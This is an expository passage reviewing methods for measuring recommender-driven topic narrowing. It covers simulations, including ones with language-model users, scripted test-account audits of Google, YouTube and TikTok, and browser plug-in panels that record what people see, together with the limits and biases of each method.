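*Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems* (Wang and Chang, 2026) models a feed in which an algorithm supplies some posts, drawn from topics the user has shared before, and the accounts the user follows supply the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variety of what users reposted was 0.57 with no algorithm. It peaked at 0.61 when the algorithm supplied 12% of posts, returned to 0.57 at about 35% and fell to 0.36 at 100%. A small share of algorithmic posts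 adds topics that are scarce among the accounts a person follows, while a large share leaves little room for anything else.

Wang and Chang then fitted the model to 18,076 Twitter users who reposted members of the US Congress between 2014 and 2018, and estimated that the algorithm's share had reached 50% by 2018. They inferred this figure from changes in what people reposted, because they had no record of what Twitter showed anyone. They set the share to zero for 2014 and 2015 because Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016. Average reposts per user rose from 13 to 43 over the period, which by itself raises measured variety, since someone who reposts once can cover only one topic. Wang and Chang acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new timeline from the effects of the growth in reposting and the 2016 presidential election.

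### Algorithms against newspaper editors

Another approach uses real articles and real readers' histories and simulates only the selection. In *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018) took 1,000 articles that the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* published in September 2016. For each article, they worked out which three others different methods would recommend from a pool of 21,973, using the histories of 500 readers for the methods that needed them. They compared these recommendations with those of the newspaper's editors. The table shows the average topic distance between the original and recommended articles, with higher numbers meaning less similar topics.

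| Basis of recommendation | Topic distance |
|---|---|
| Choices of readers with similar histories | 116.0 |
| Random choice | 114.6 |
| Similarity to the reader's own history | 96.2 |
| Overall popularity | 95.6 |
| Similarity to the current article | 94.4 |
| Editors' choice | 91.3 |
| Choices of others who read the current article | 90.0 |

Most of the differences are small compared with the spread within each method (standard deviations of 55 to 68). Still, the editors ranked near the bottom for topical distance, and often recommended articles from the same section of the paper. Matching readers with similar tastes by their whole histories produced as much topical distance as choosing articles at random. Personalisation therefore doesn't have to narrow the range of topics, and one algorithm can differ more from another than from an editor.

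However, the measure doesn't describe the variety of a whole feed. A system that sent a reader from every article to the same football story would often score well. The study also covered only one quality newspaper, left out differences in viewpoint and had no feedback loop. Möller and colleagues warn that the methods under-represented rare topics, and that the share of these topics would shrink further if the system kept learning from its own recommendations.

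### Can language models stand in for users?

In the models above, users follow simple formulas. The June 2026 simulation by Yang and colleagues instead used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to simulate about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys. Each simulated shopper had a profile based on a real customer's history and a memory of its recent choices. In every round the recommender offered five products, the shopper chose one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the results.

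One study tested whether generative recommenders deepen information cocoons. A conventional recommender scores products one by one. A generative recommender represents each product as a short sequence of codes, roughly from broad to fine, and recommends a product by generating its sequence, much as a language model generates words. After 15 rounds with office products, the average Jaccard overlap between shoppers' lists was 0.223 and 0.138 for the two conventional systems, against 0.108 and 0.064 for the generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. For comparison, two lists of five that share two products score 0.25. The pattern did not hold for toys, where TIGER had the lowest overlap (0.014) but OneRec had the highest (0.057).

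The generative systems usually narrowed less, but they could still narrow. In TIGER's office recommendations, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of the total in the first round and 87% in the last, so by the end most recommendations came from a few broad groups of products. A larger version of OneRec kept more of its codes in use than smaller versions did.

Yang and colleagues did not calibrate their simulated shoppers against real behaviour and ran each set-up only once, so they warn against treating the size of the effects as an estimate for real shops. The shoppers also had to choose one of the five products in every round and could not leave, search for something else or reject the whole list. Every round therefore gave the recommender a positive signal about something it had offered, which probably strengthens the feedback loop.

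So far, the evidence suggests that language models don't imitate people well. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 human role-players and found that the simulators were "excessively cooperative" and lacked realistic frustration. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites findings that tests with simulated users give poor estimates of how AI agents perform. Both papers concern interactions with AI assistants, but *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found a related fault in simulated users of recommenders. A setting meant to control only how long they browsed also affected what they preferred.

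*Mirroring Users* (2025) reports that fine-tuning language models on users' feedback in recommender systems brought them significantly closer to real users' preferences. But people gave that feedback on items a recommender had already selected, which is the problem Chaney and colleagues identified. A simulated user trained on it may therefore reproduce the old recommender's selection patterns as if they were human preferences.

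Small errors also matter more in a loop than in a single choice. In the two-topic feed, a simulator that turned a 51/49 preference into 60/40 would produce in four rounds the narrowing that should take 40 rounds. A simulator that left out boredom would predict a feed made up entirely of A, when the real one might settle at 83% A. Researchers therefore need to check how simulated users respond to repetition over months against records of what real people saw and did. Until they do, using language models as simulated users makes a simulation more detailed, but its results are not evidence about real feeds. Some researchers instead let language models operate test accounts on live platforms, so at least the recommender is real.

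## Automated test accounts: probing live platforms with scripted users

A test account, or sock puppet, is an account that researchers create and a program operates. The program searches, watches or scrolls according to a script, and the researchers record what the platform shows it. They know the account's whole history because they wrote it. If two accounts differ in a single respect, such as the politics of the videos they have watched, any consistent difference between their feeds must come from that difference in history. Test accounts can therefore help separate the algorithm's influence on a feed from the user's.

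### Setting up a fair comparison

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work running test accounts takes. Before the presidential election, the team opened 21 new accounts every week for 27 weeks. All had common American names and ages between 22 and 24, and each had its own phone of the same model. TikTok infers location from both GPS and the internet connection, so the team set false coordinates in New York, Texas or Georgia and routed each phone's traffic to match.

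The team trained each account for one day by playing up to 400 videos from channels that supported either Democrats or Republicans. For the next six days, the accounts played whatever the For You feed recommended, and the team compared those recommendations. Three accounts a week, all in Georgia, skipped the training and served as a neutral comparison. After each week, the team wiped the phones and started again. Of 567 runs, 323 succeeded.

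Even perfectly matched accounts don't see the same things. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, lists the reasons this happens on search engines: the index changes constantly, data centres hold slightly different copies of it, and companies run experiments on random users. The researchers ran the same Google searches in two identical browsers for a week. The browsers got almost exactly the same results, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.998, but their order varied. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, averaged 0.88.

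A researcher who compared only one liberal and one conservative account would mistake all this noise for personalisation. Hannák and colleagues reduced it by sending each query from every account at the same time, to the same data centre and from neighbouring internet addresses. They also ran a duplicate of one account in each experiment to measure the noise that remained. If the duplicates differ at 10% of positions, and a test account differs from them at 15%, only the extra five percentage points count as personalisation.

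They also had to keep one search from affecting the next. When they searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain "urban outfitters", the results included the chain's shops in Hawaii as well as the one in Boston. This effect disappeared after 10 minutes, so the accounts waited 11 minutes between searches.

### Early tests of Google

Hannák and colleagues applied the method in 2012 and 2013, first to real people. They recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users, whose browsers ran the same 80 searches. Two nearly empty accounts made each search at the same time. On Google, the real users' results differed from those of the nearly empty accounts 11.7 percentage points more often than the two nearly empty accounts' results differed from each other. On Bing, the gap was 15.8 points. The Google result is the source of the figure of about 11% that researchers in 2016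 had no benchmark for judging. It refers to individual results, including ones that only changed position, so it doesn't mean that 11% of searches led to different information.

The researchers then tried to find the cause with test accounts that varied in age, gender, browser, search history and other features. Only the location of the user's internet address and whether they were logged in had a measurable effect. When the team examined real users' personalised Google results by hand, most of the differences were also local, such as branches of a shop in different towns. Political searches were also among the most personalised, particularly on Bing.

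The real users' searches all went through one proxy server and so appeared to come from the same place, yet Google still returned shops from elsewhere, presumably because their accounts indicated where they lived. New test accounts had no such history, so an audit that used only them would have missed this.

In *Burst of the Filter Bubble?* (2018), Mario Haim and colleagues tested Google News in Germany with a small number of artificial accounts that had different personas or interests. They studied both implicit personalisation, which the software infers from behaviour, and explicit personalisation, which users set themselves. Implicit personalisation had small effects on the diversity of content, and they found no other support for the filter bubble. But Google News over-represented some outlets and under-represented others that had large audiences. The researchers needed an outside baseline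 to see this bias, because comparing accounts with one another can't reveal a bias they all share.

### Why two YouTube audits seem to disagree

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 test accounts. Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from "very left" to "very right", for 30 seconds each. The researchers scored each video by the politics of the Twitter users who had shared it. After the training, they recorded each account's YouTube homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 videos.

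Homepage recommendations largely matched the accounts' training. The first recommendation was left or very left 77% of the time for very-left accounts, and right or very right 81.7% of the time for very-right accounts. Opposing material also appeared, at rates of about 16% for the very-left accounts and 8% for the very-right ones.

There was less evidence of a slide into extremism. Over 20 videos, the average slant of the matching videos that very-right accounts watched moved from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. The share of very-right videos was 70% above its starting level at the first step, but only 37% above it by the end. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. Although that share is small, 36% of accounts received at least one such recommendation.

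Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They started from the recorded viewing of real Americans in a panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen. For each of 125 viewing histories, four accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then carried on with the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three ignored that person's choices and followed fixed rules:

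- watch the top video in the sidebar;
- watch a random video from the first 30 in the sidebar;
- watch a random video from the first 15 on the homepage.

The researchers call the last three accounts "counterfactual bots" because they show what would have happened if the person had let YouTube choose the videos. On average, these accounts watched less partisan videos than the account that replayed the real history. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate.

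The two audits mostly differ in their baselines. In Haroon and colleagues' data, the first recommendation was right or very right for 81.7% of very-right accounts and about 44% of centrist ones, so very-right accounts got more partisan recommendations than centrists did. But the very-right accounts had watched only very-right videos in training, so their recommendations were more mixed than the videos they had watched. Haroon and colleagues mainly asked whether people with different politics see different things, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues asked whether YouTube pushes people further than they go themselves. The answer to the first question can be yes even if the answer to the second is no.

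The second answer is weaker than it looks, however, because the real viewers chose the videos in the replayed history partly from what YouTube had offered them. Suppose YouTube offers a viewer ten videos, three of them far-right, and the viewer watches only those three. The viewer's history will then be more extreme than the average recommendation, and YouTube will appear to have a moderating effect, although it recommended all three. The experiment shows that clicking recommendations blindly leads to less extreme videos than these viewers chose, but it can't show what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended nothing.

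Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube responds when a viewer's tastes change. Accounts that had watched far-right videos switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, whether the account had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos beforehand. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer far-right history, with a few far-right videos left after 90 centrist ones.

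Audits also disagree about YouTube's overall political lean. Haroon and colleagues' centrist accounts got more right-leaning than left-leaning recommendations, and so did accounts trained on an even mixture of videos. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), an audit with 360 accounts, found the opposite. The two teams classified videos' political lean differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. For instance, a score based on Twitter leaves out videos that too few people have tweeted about.

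All of this describes YouTube in or before 2023. Short videos have since become a larger part of the site. A 2025 study of YouTube Shorts found that recommendations moved quickly from political subjects to entertainment (discussed in Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*).

### TikTok in 2024 and 2026

TikTok suits this method because users do less to shape its For You feed than they do to shape most other feeds. Ibrahim and colleagues collected more than 280,000 recommendations and had three language models classify the politics of the roughly one quarter that had English transcripts. Both Democratic and Republican accounts got more material that favoured their side than the neutral accounts did, so the feed responded to training. But Republican accounts got about 11.5% more material that matched their politics than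 Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more material from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

Most of the imbalance came from videos that criticised an account's own party. Videos criticising Democrats made up 14.2% of the partisan videos that Democratic accounts received, while videos criticising Republicans made up 5.8% for Republican accounts. Videos praising the other party were about equally rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%. The researchers built 48 models that predicted recommendations from likes, comments, views and similar public metrics, and none could explain the gap.

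That doesn't prove that TikTok favoured Republicans. The company also uses signals outsiders can't see, such as how long people watch. The training wasn't perfectly matched either, since eight of the 12 Democratic source channels belonged to politicians in office, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the kind of channel they watch, the accounts may have differed in more than their politics. Each account lasted only a week, so the results describe how TikTok treats new users.

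Pecher and colleagues followed accounts for longer and looked beyond elections. They ran 68 accounts through US connections in September 2025 and January 2026. Most accounts took one side on one of four disputed topics (a flat earth, vaccines, climate change or US politics). The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to check from each video's description and transcript whether it matched the account's interest. The accounts watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two. They did the same for cooking videos, the neutral topic.

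Thirty-two accounts began with 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on their disputed topic. Within days about 70% of their feed matched their interests, but nearly all of that was cooking. Another 25 videos on the disputed topic barely changed this. A further 32 accounts began with the disputed topic alone, and watched cooking only when TikTok offered it. Over 15 days, each group of eight accounts received very different amounts of its topic:

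| Topic | Videos on that topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Accounts scripted to favour politics got a mostly political feed from the second day onward, with cooking making up a steady quarter or so. For the other topics, cooking gradually took over. This is partly because the script favoured every cooking video but only one side of the disputed topic. However, the script was the same for all four topics, so it can't explain why political videos stayed common while climate change videos disappeared. Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference either, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics are both very widely used. TikTok may be limiting topics that attract misinformation, which would be consistent with its search function often blocking the researchers' phrases about climate change.

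Accounts that watched one side in US politics mostly kept seeing that side, but their feeds did not become more one-sided over time. In January 2026, four more accounts watched both sides equally. Their political recommendations leaned strongly towards critics of Donald Trump, scoring about −0.7 on a scale where −1 would mean only videos from his critics. The score moved to −0.8 in nine days.

This lean is the opposite of the one Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2024. One possible explanation is that TikTok tends to circulate attacks on the party in power, which was the Democrats in 2024 and the Republicans in 2026. Neither team tested this, and four accounts are too few to settle it. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may have affected the result. Several members of their team had reported in 2025 that earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and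 that the audits' findings soon went out of date.

### Browsing on other sites

Most audits train an account only on the platform they study. But Google owns YouTube and runs tracking software on many news sites, and its privacy policy allows it to use the data it collects there to personalise recommendations. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation*, tested whether reading articles on other sites changes what YouTube recommends.

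The test accounts were fresh browser profiles not logged in to Google. Each played one sports video, because YouTube's homepage shows no recommendations until a visitor has watched something. The team recorded the resulting homepage as the baseline. Then, on each of five days, the browsers visited 20 news articles and returned to YouTube. Some profiles used Chrome with default settings, which allow tracking between sites, and others used Brave, which blocks it. A control group visited no articles.

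The first results, from 100 profiles, concern articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had labelled as misinformation. The researchers used a language model to measure how closely the titles and transcripts of recommended videos resembled known false claims. After the visits, average similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome but didn't rise in Brave. The increase in Chrome is very small, since the maximum similarity is 1. It also doesn't show that YouTube recommended more false videos, because a video that debunks a claim uses much the same words as one that spreads it. So far, the study is better evidence that browsing elsewhere can affect YouTube's recommendations than that the effect is harmful. The team has not yet reported whether reading left-wing or right-wing news shifts the politics of the recommendations.

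### Agents that imitate particular people

In the PersonaAct study, Zhao and colleagues tried to make test accounts behave more like people. They recorded two users of Chinese short-video apps watching 1,719 videos, and an AI interviewer asked both users about their habits. The researchers then trained a model to predict, from a new video's frames and sound, how long each user would watch it. The resulting agents, Persona A and Persona B, could respond to videos the users had never seen, unlike accounts that only replay a recorded viewing history.

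On new accounts at the video site Bilibili, the number of categories in each run of 50 videos fell by 20% for Persona A and 40% for Persona B after 800 videos. The fall is measured from the accounts' first days, when a recommender has no data about the user and would be expected to show many subjects. Some decline is therefore likely on any service that learns from its users, and the study had no account that watched at random, so it can't show how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

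The team's other measure, Bubble Escape Potential, comes from two phases of viewing. The agent first watches 400 videos as usual. For the next 400 it reverses its habits, so that a video it would have watched for longer than 90% of others gets a viewing time shorter than 90% of others. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the categories in the two phases, without the square root that Vrijenhoek and colleagues apply, so a higher score means that the feed changed more. A feed that went from 80% comedy and 20% music to the reverse would score 0.28. The measured scores were:

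| Platform | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a bubble is easiest to escape on Bilibili, and that Douyin's feed changed very little when Persona B's behaviour changed. On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% to 6.25% of Persona A's feed and several kinds of music video appeared, though other old categories remained.

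The experiment has no control like the duplicate that Hannák and colleagues used. Here, that would be an agent that keeps the same habits for all 800 videos. Feeds vary from day to day, and even random variation produces a score above zero. With 100 equally common categories, two random samples of 400 videos from an unchanged feed would score about 0.09, not far below the 0.11 for Persona B on Douyin. Each score also comes from one persona on one platform, so the ranking of the three apps is uncertain.

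### Do the results apply to real people?

Bodo and colleagues raised the main objection to test accounts before most of these studies were done. An audit can show that changing an artificial profile changes the output, but they argue that without a comparison with real users, nobody can tell whether the same effect occurs outside the test.

In one YouTube audit, Haroon and colleagues' scripted accounts watched 100 political videos in a row, all with the same leaning. By contrast, only about half of the 24,871 real viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled contained even a minute of news, and roughly 1% consisted mainly of far-right material. Haroon's accounts also took every "up next" recommendation, and the team acknowledges that it has no data on what real users click.

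Replaying real histories answers the first part of the objection. The platform receives a sequence of videos that a real person watched, and researchers can weight the results by how common each type of viewer is. But the replay squeezed months of viewing into two or three days, halved the viewing times and left out everything people watched on their phones. More importantly, the Nielsen panel recorded what people watched but not what YouTube offered them, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues couldn't check whether an account with a person's history received the same recommendations as that person. And once the replay ends, the counterfactual accounts click according to a rule, unlike real viewers.

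Agents like those of Zhao and colleagues are meant to solve this last problem by choosing as a person would, but so far they do it poorly. The agent's predictions of Persona A's viewing time were off by 5.1 seconds on average, while the real person watched a typical video for only 5 seconds. For Persona B the average error was 19.1 seconds, the same as for a language model without the training, although the trained agent had a smaller error relative to viewing time. The interviews added little, since removing the persona from Persona A's agent raised its relative error by less than 3%. Two people also can't represent the users of apps with hundreds of millions of viewers, however well a model imitates them.

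The most direct check would be to run an agent alongside the person it imitates and compare the two feeds. Hannák and colleagues' test of Google came close, because a real account and an empty one can make the same search at the same moment. A feed is harder to test this way because it depends on weeks of earlier behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues instead surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users about their feeds. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report an increase in content from their own side, which is consistent with the audit. But the sample was not representative, and people's impressions of their feeds are much less reliable than records of what they were shown.

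Test accounts will still differ from people in some ways, even with better agents. A test account has no friends who send it links and no opinions that a video could change, so it can't show whether a feed affects what people think. Observing real users would avoid this artificiality, but Bodo and colleagues point out that researchers can't hold real people's circumstances constant, that a representative sample is expensive to recruit, and that recording what people see on their screens intrudes on their privacy.

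## Browser plug-in panels: how they record what people see

Members of a plug-in panel install a browser extension, a small program that can read the pages the browser displays, and keep using their own accounts. Unlike the Nielsen panel used in one of the YouTube audits, this kind of panel can record what a platform offered people as well as what they chose.

### One page view through Robin

Bodo and colleagues described the design of Robin in unusual detail, including the parts that caused trouble. When a panel member opens a page, such as an article on a Dutch news site, the plug-in checks the address against a whitelist of sites the researchers may observe. If the site is not on the list, the request goes straight to the site and Robin keeps no copy. If it is, the plug-in sends the traffic through a proxy, a server that the research team runs between the browser and the site.

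Most sites encrypt their traffic so that nobody in between can read it. Robin's proxy decrypts the traffic, copies it and encrypts it again before passing it on, so the page looks the same to the user. Hackers use the same method to steal data, but here the users have agreed to it. Filters written for each site then delete passwords, card numbers, private messages and information about people who never agreed to take part. The organisation that manages the panel also insisted on removing home and email addresses, which the researchers could legally have kept. The remaining data is encrypted and sent to SURF, the Dutch computing service for universities. The team promised to delete the raw data five years after its last publication.

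Besides the article, the stored copy includes the headlines, advertisements and prices that the site showed this person, the data that the site and its trackers collected from them, and what they did next, such as sharing the article or searching for something related. Robin had to record all of this because an experience cocoon spans many services.

The whitelist limits which sites the plug-in can record. For each site, a researcher had to fill in a form explaining why the study needed it and what private data it might contain, and a joint ethics board had to approve the request. The team expected to list several hundred sites, including news outlets, political parties, shops, search engines and social media. Adding a site later could mean asking every participant for consent again.

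*Improving the quality of individual-level online information tracking*, by Adam, Makhortykh and colleagues, presents WebTrack, an extension that can record everything except the sites on a deny list, such as banks and medical services. The researchers used it in Germany and Switzerland in the spring of 2020. Political pages on news sites made up about 2.5% of all recorded visits, while political pages of any kind made up 12%, so a whitelist of news sites alone would have missed almost four-fifths of the political visits. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers identified political pages with a dictionary of political terms, which misclassifies some pages. Robin's whitelist also covered much more than news.

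Bodo and colleagues planned to recruit 1,600 members of the LISS panel and observe them for 24 months. LISS is a publicly funded survey panel that resembles the Dutch population in age, education and income. In a test of the consent procedure, 50% of people agreed. The rate in the real recruitment was slightly lower, so the team would have needed to invite more than 3,200 people to reach its target.

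Robin could not record what these people did on phones, tablets or smart televisions, which Bodo and colleagues considered its most important limitation. So it missed everything people saw in apps. In principle, a specially configured phone could also send its traffic through the proxy, but an ordinary plug-in can't configure a phone to do this.

### Four ways to capture a feed

A proxy copies what a site sends, whatever the page looks like. This takes a lot of technical work, and the researchers have to be willing to decrypt people's traffic. In *Automated Tracking Approaches for Studying Online Media Use*, Christner, Urman and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier proxy tool, Roxy, that skipped encrypted pages to protect privacy. Once most websites had switched to encryption, Roxy was no longer fully usable. A proxy's records also don't show by themselves whether something a site sent appeared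 on the screen, since a page may load posts that the user never scrolls to.

Other plug-ins read the page after the browser has assembled it. Haim and Nienierza (2019) built an open-source one for Facebook, which they describe in *Computational observation*. Each time the participant scrolled, the plug-in looked for new posts and recorded each one's text, images, links, author, number of likes, position in the feed and any reason Facebook gave for showing it. It also recorded whether the participant liked a post or clicked its link.

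The plug-in saved only posts that Facebook marked as public, to protect the participants' friends. Participants estimated that about 40% of their feeds came from private individuals, so the recordings may leave out a large part of what they saw. Any measure of variety calculated from the recordings describes only the public part of the feed, which could be less or more varied than the whole.

An extension can also intercept the data that the platform sends to the page. When a user scrolls, the page requests more posts, and the platform usually sends them as structured data, with separate fields for the author, text and time. This data is tidier than text read off a page and may include details that the page never displays. But it can also include posts the user never reaches, and the platform can change its format without notice.

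Combining this data with a reading of the page itself is useful, but matching the two is awkward. Kohlbrenner, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rally and WebScience* that the part of an extension that can access network requests is separate from the part that can read the page, and browsers provide no reliable link between them. Their toolkit, WebScience, gives every page visit its own number so that researchers can match data from the two parts.

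WebTrack saves a snapshot of the page's code, so researchers can decide later what to extract and can use it for questions nobody had thought of at the time. However, it takes only one snapshot per visit. That is enough to capture a newspaper article, but it is a serious drawback for social media feeds, which keep loading posts as the user scrolls.

The research institute GESIS in Cologne took over WebTrack and now maintains its own plug-in, GESIS Web Tracking, for Chrome, Firefox and Edge. The plug-in uses a blocklist of about 30,000 web hosts, sorted into categories such as adult content, private communication and personal finance, and restricts recording at three levels. Although the panel was designed to record content, the data include a snapshot of the page for only 49.9% of visits, the full address for 52.8% and the site's domain for 96.0%.

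Saving content at the time of the visit is much better than reconstructing it afterwards. Researchers who buy data from commercial panels often get only a list of web addresses and have to download the pages themselves. Adam and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could no longer retrieve a quarter of the pages. The pages that do load no longer contain the headlines or advertisements that the site chose for the participant, which a study of personalisation needs.

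### Who ends up in the panel

Haim and Nienierza recruited mainly by email in the autumn of 2018, through a panel of German speakers who had volunteered for academic surveys. The number of participants fell at every stage:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Received an invitation email | 800 |
| Completed the first survey | 104 |
| Installed the plug-in | 23 |
| Completed the second survey | 8 |

Many of the people who dropped out after the first survey could not have taken part. Eighteen did not use Facebook, three used it only on mobile devices and 26 used a browser the plug-in did not support. Another 28 refused to install it. Of those who either installed it or refused, 23 people (45%) installed it, close to Robin's consent rate. That group was too small for statistical analysis, and Haim and Nienierza treated the study as a test of the technology.

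People who agree to take part do not always install the software. In the WebTrack study, 3,249 people agreed, but the researchers recorded at least one visit from only 1,185, or 36%. Participants had to find the extension, add it to their browser and log in with a personal code, and some dropped out at each step. If a panel had both this rate and Robin's 50%, 100 invitations would yield 18 people with a working plug-in, and a panel of 1,600 would need almost 8,800 invitations.

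These losses matter most when the people who leave differ from those who stay. Adam and colleagues found that installation seemed to worsen the shortage of older people, especially older women, and of people with less education. Bodo and colleagues also expected privacy-conscious people to be more likely to refuse the more clearly researchers explain what they will record, a bias that is harder to measure. Those people may also use ad blockers or reject tracking cookies, which would probably make their feeds less personalised than those in the sample.

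Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, advertised studies to American Firefox users aged 19 or over through its Rally programme, and about 6,500 people signed up. Between March and September 2022, 2,709 of them took part in a pilot study of political and COVID-19 news. That is a large group for this kind of research. In Kohlbrenner and colleagues' survey of earlier studies, those that built their own recording software had a median of 157 participants, against 2,651 for those that got their data from a research data provider. But everyone in Rally had volunteered and used the same minority browser, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that the sample has "significant unmeasured bias". One researcher who had wanted 100,000 participants from Rally enrolled about 5,000 and blamed a cumbersome sign-up process.

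GESIS recruits from an existing survey panel, the GESIS Panel.dbd, and invites only people who go online with a desktop or laptop and mainly use one of the three supported browsers. Members get €5 for installing the plug-in within 14 days of the invitation, and another €5 for each month in which they use the browser on at least 15 days. The monthly rule is a sensible way to keep data coming in steadily, but it may favour heavy users, because someone who turns on the computer twice a week earns nothing from it.

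According to GESIS (2025), the payments followed an experiment in two recruitment rounds in 2023, each for 60 days of recording. The institute combined an unconditional payment of €0 or €5 with a conditional one of €0, €10, €25 or €40. Testing all eight combinations lets it separate the effects of the two payments and check whether money changes who joins, which matters more for bias than how many join. Recruitment for permanent recording began in 2024.

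Researchers can correct part of the bias by weighting, which adjusts for the number of people in each group but not for panel members who are unlike the rest of their group. Suppose half the population went to university, and news makes up 30% of graduates' feeds and 10% of everyone else's. The true average is 20%. In a panel where 80% are graduates, the average is 26%, and giving each group its proper weight brings it back to 20%. But if the few non-graduates who installed the plug-in are unusually keen on news, and it makes up 20% of their feeds, the weighted average is 25%, and researchers can't tell from the recordings that it is wrong.

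### Behaviour under observation

People who know researchers are watching may avoid an extremist site or read more serious news than usual. Ethics and law require researchers to keep participants aware of the recording, but Bodo and colleagues note that people behave more naturally when they forget about it. Adam and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this effect directly, because that would require comparing recorded behaviour with behaviour that nobody recorded.

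Most plug-ins also let people stop the recording. WebTrack has a private mode and reminds people to turn it off. In GESIS's version, private mode hides the site and its content but still logs the visit. Researchers can therefore count the hidden visits, but the plug-in records nothing when someone switches to a phone or another browser. In Haim and Nienierza's study, participants could inspect their data and delete any of it, and none of the 23 did. They may have had nothing they wanted to hide, or people who did may have already refused to take part.

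In a personalised feed, a change in behaviour can also change what the person sees. If being observed leads a participant to stop clicking on angry political posts for the first few weeks, the platform may start to show fewer of them, and the plug-in will accurately record a feed that the study helped to produce. Long panels are less affected by this than short ones, provided that participants eventually return to their old habits.

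### Desktop-only coverage

A plug-in records only what happens in the browser where it is installed. Adam and colleagues cite Swiss research in which every social group spent most of its online time on mobile devices. Some popular feeds also exist mainly as phone apps. Commercial trackers can cover both phones and computers, but many people are unwilling to install a tracker on every device.

The missing phone data also make the desktop data harder to interpret. Someone who uses the same account on both devices may watch football clips on the phone at lunch and find football at the top of the feed on the computer that evening. The plug-in records the football in the feed but not the phone viewing that prompted it, so a researcher could easily conclude that the platform had pushed the subject on someone who had shown no interest in it. People may also use the computer for work and news and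 the phone for entertainment, so data from either device alone would make what they see look narrower than it is.

### Time on screen and attention

The time a page was open may not match the time someone spent reading it. Many studies estimate viewing time from the interval between page loads, which worked well when people looked at one page at a time. Kohlbrenner and colleagues give an example of how browser tabs make this method inaccurate. A user reads page A for 30 seconds, opens a link to page B in a new tab, reads B for 17 seconds, and then returns to A for another 45 seconds before clicking through to page C. The user has spent 75 seconds on A and 17 on B. The interval method gives 30 seconds for A and 62 for B, which wrongly suggests that B interested the user more.

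WebScience instead counts the time during which a page is in the active tab of the active window, and stops counting when a lack of mouse and keyboard activity suggests that the user has stepped away. Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared the methods on about 4.5 million page visits by 1,817 Rally participants. The interval method differed from WebScience by at least 25% for 36.7% of visits, and measuring the time from opening a page to closing it differed by that much for 38.2%. The typical error was larger for younger participants, probably because they keep more tabs open. A study that used either method to compare age groups could therefore mistake a difference in tab habits for a difference in interest.

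WebScience's figure is also an estimate, and it may be too low for someone who watches a long video without touching the mouse. In feeds, time on the page also doesn't show which posts the person looked at. Scrolling data helps a little. In 48% of the Facebook sessions that Haim and Nienierza recorded, the participant did not scroll, so only the posts at the top can have appeared on the screen. The plug-in still saved every public post that Facebook had loaded. Counting all of them as exposure would overstate how many posts people saw, and probably how varied they were.

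A visit to Facebook is hard to define. The plug-in counted each page refresh as a new session, which gave an average of 296 sessions per person in two weeks. If sessions less than five minutes apart are counted as one, the average drops to 54.

### When a site changes its layout

To find the number of likes on a post, a plug-in needs a selector, a kind of address within the page's code. If the site's designers move the number or rename the box around it, the selector no longer matches anything. The plug-in usually keeps running but records less, and a researcher who doesn't notice may later mistake the missing data for a change in the feed.

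Haim and Nienierza kept the selectors on their own server, and each copy of the plug-in regularly fetched the latest set. When Facebook's layout changed, they could correct the selectors without publishing a new version, which at the time could mean waiting up to two weeks for Mozilla's review. If researchers save page snapshots, they can also correct a selector later and extract the data again from the original code.

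Layout changes can also break the privacy filters. Robin's filters depended on how each site transferred its data, so even a small change could let through a private message that the filter used to delete. Bodo and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee the filters would remove all unwanted data. WebTrack's social media filters also need constant upkeep. A filter failure is worse than a gap in the data because participants agreed to take part on the understanding that the filters worked.

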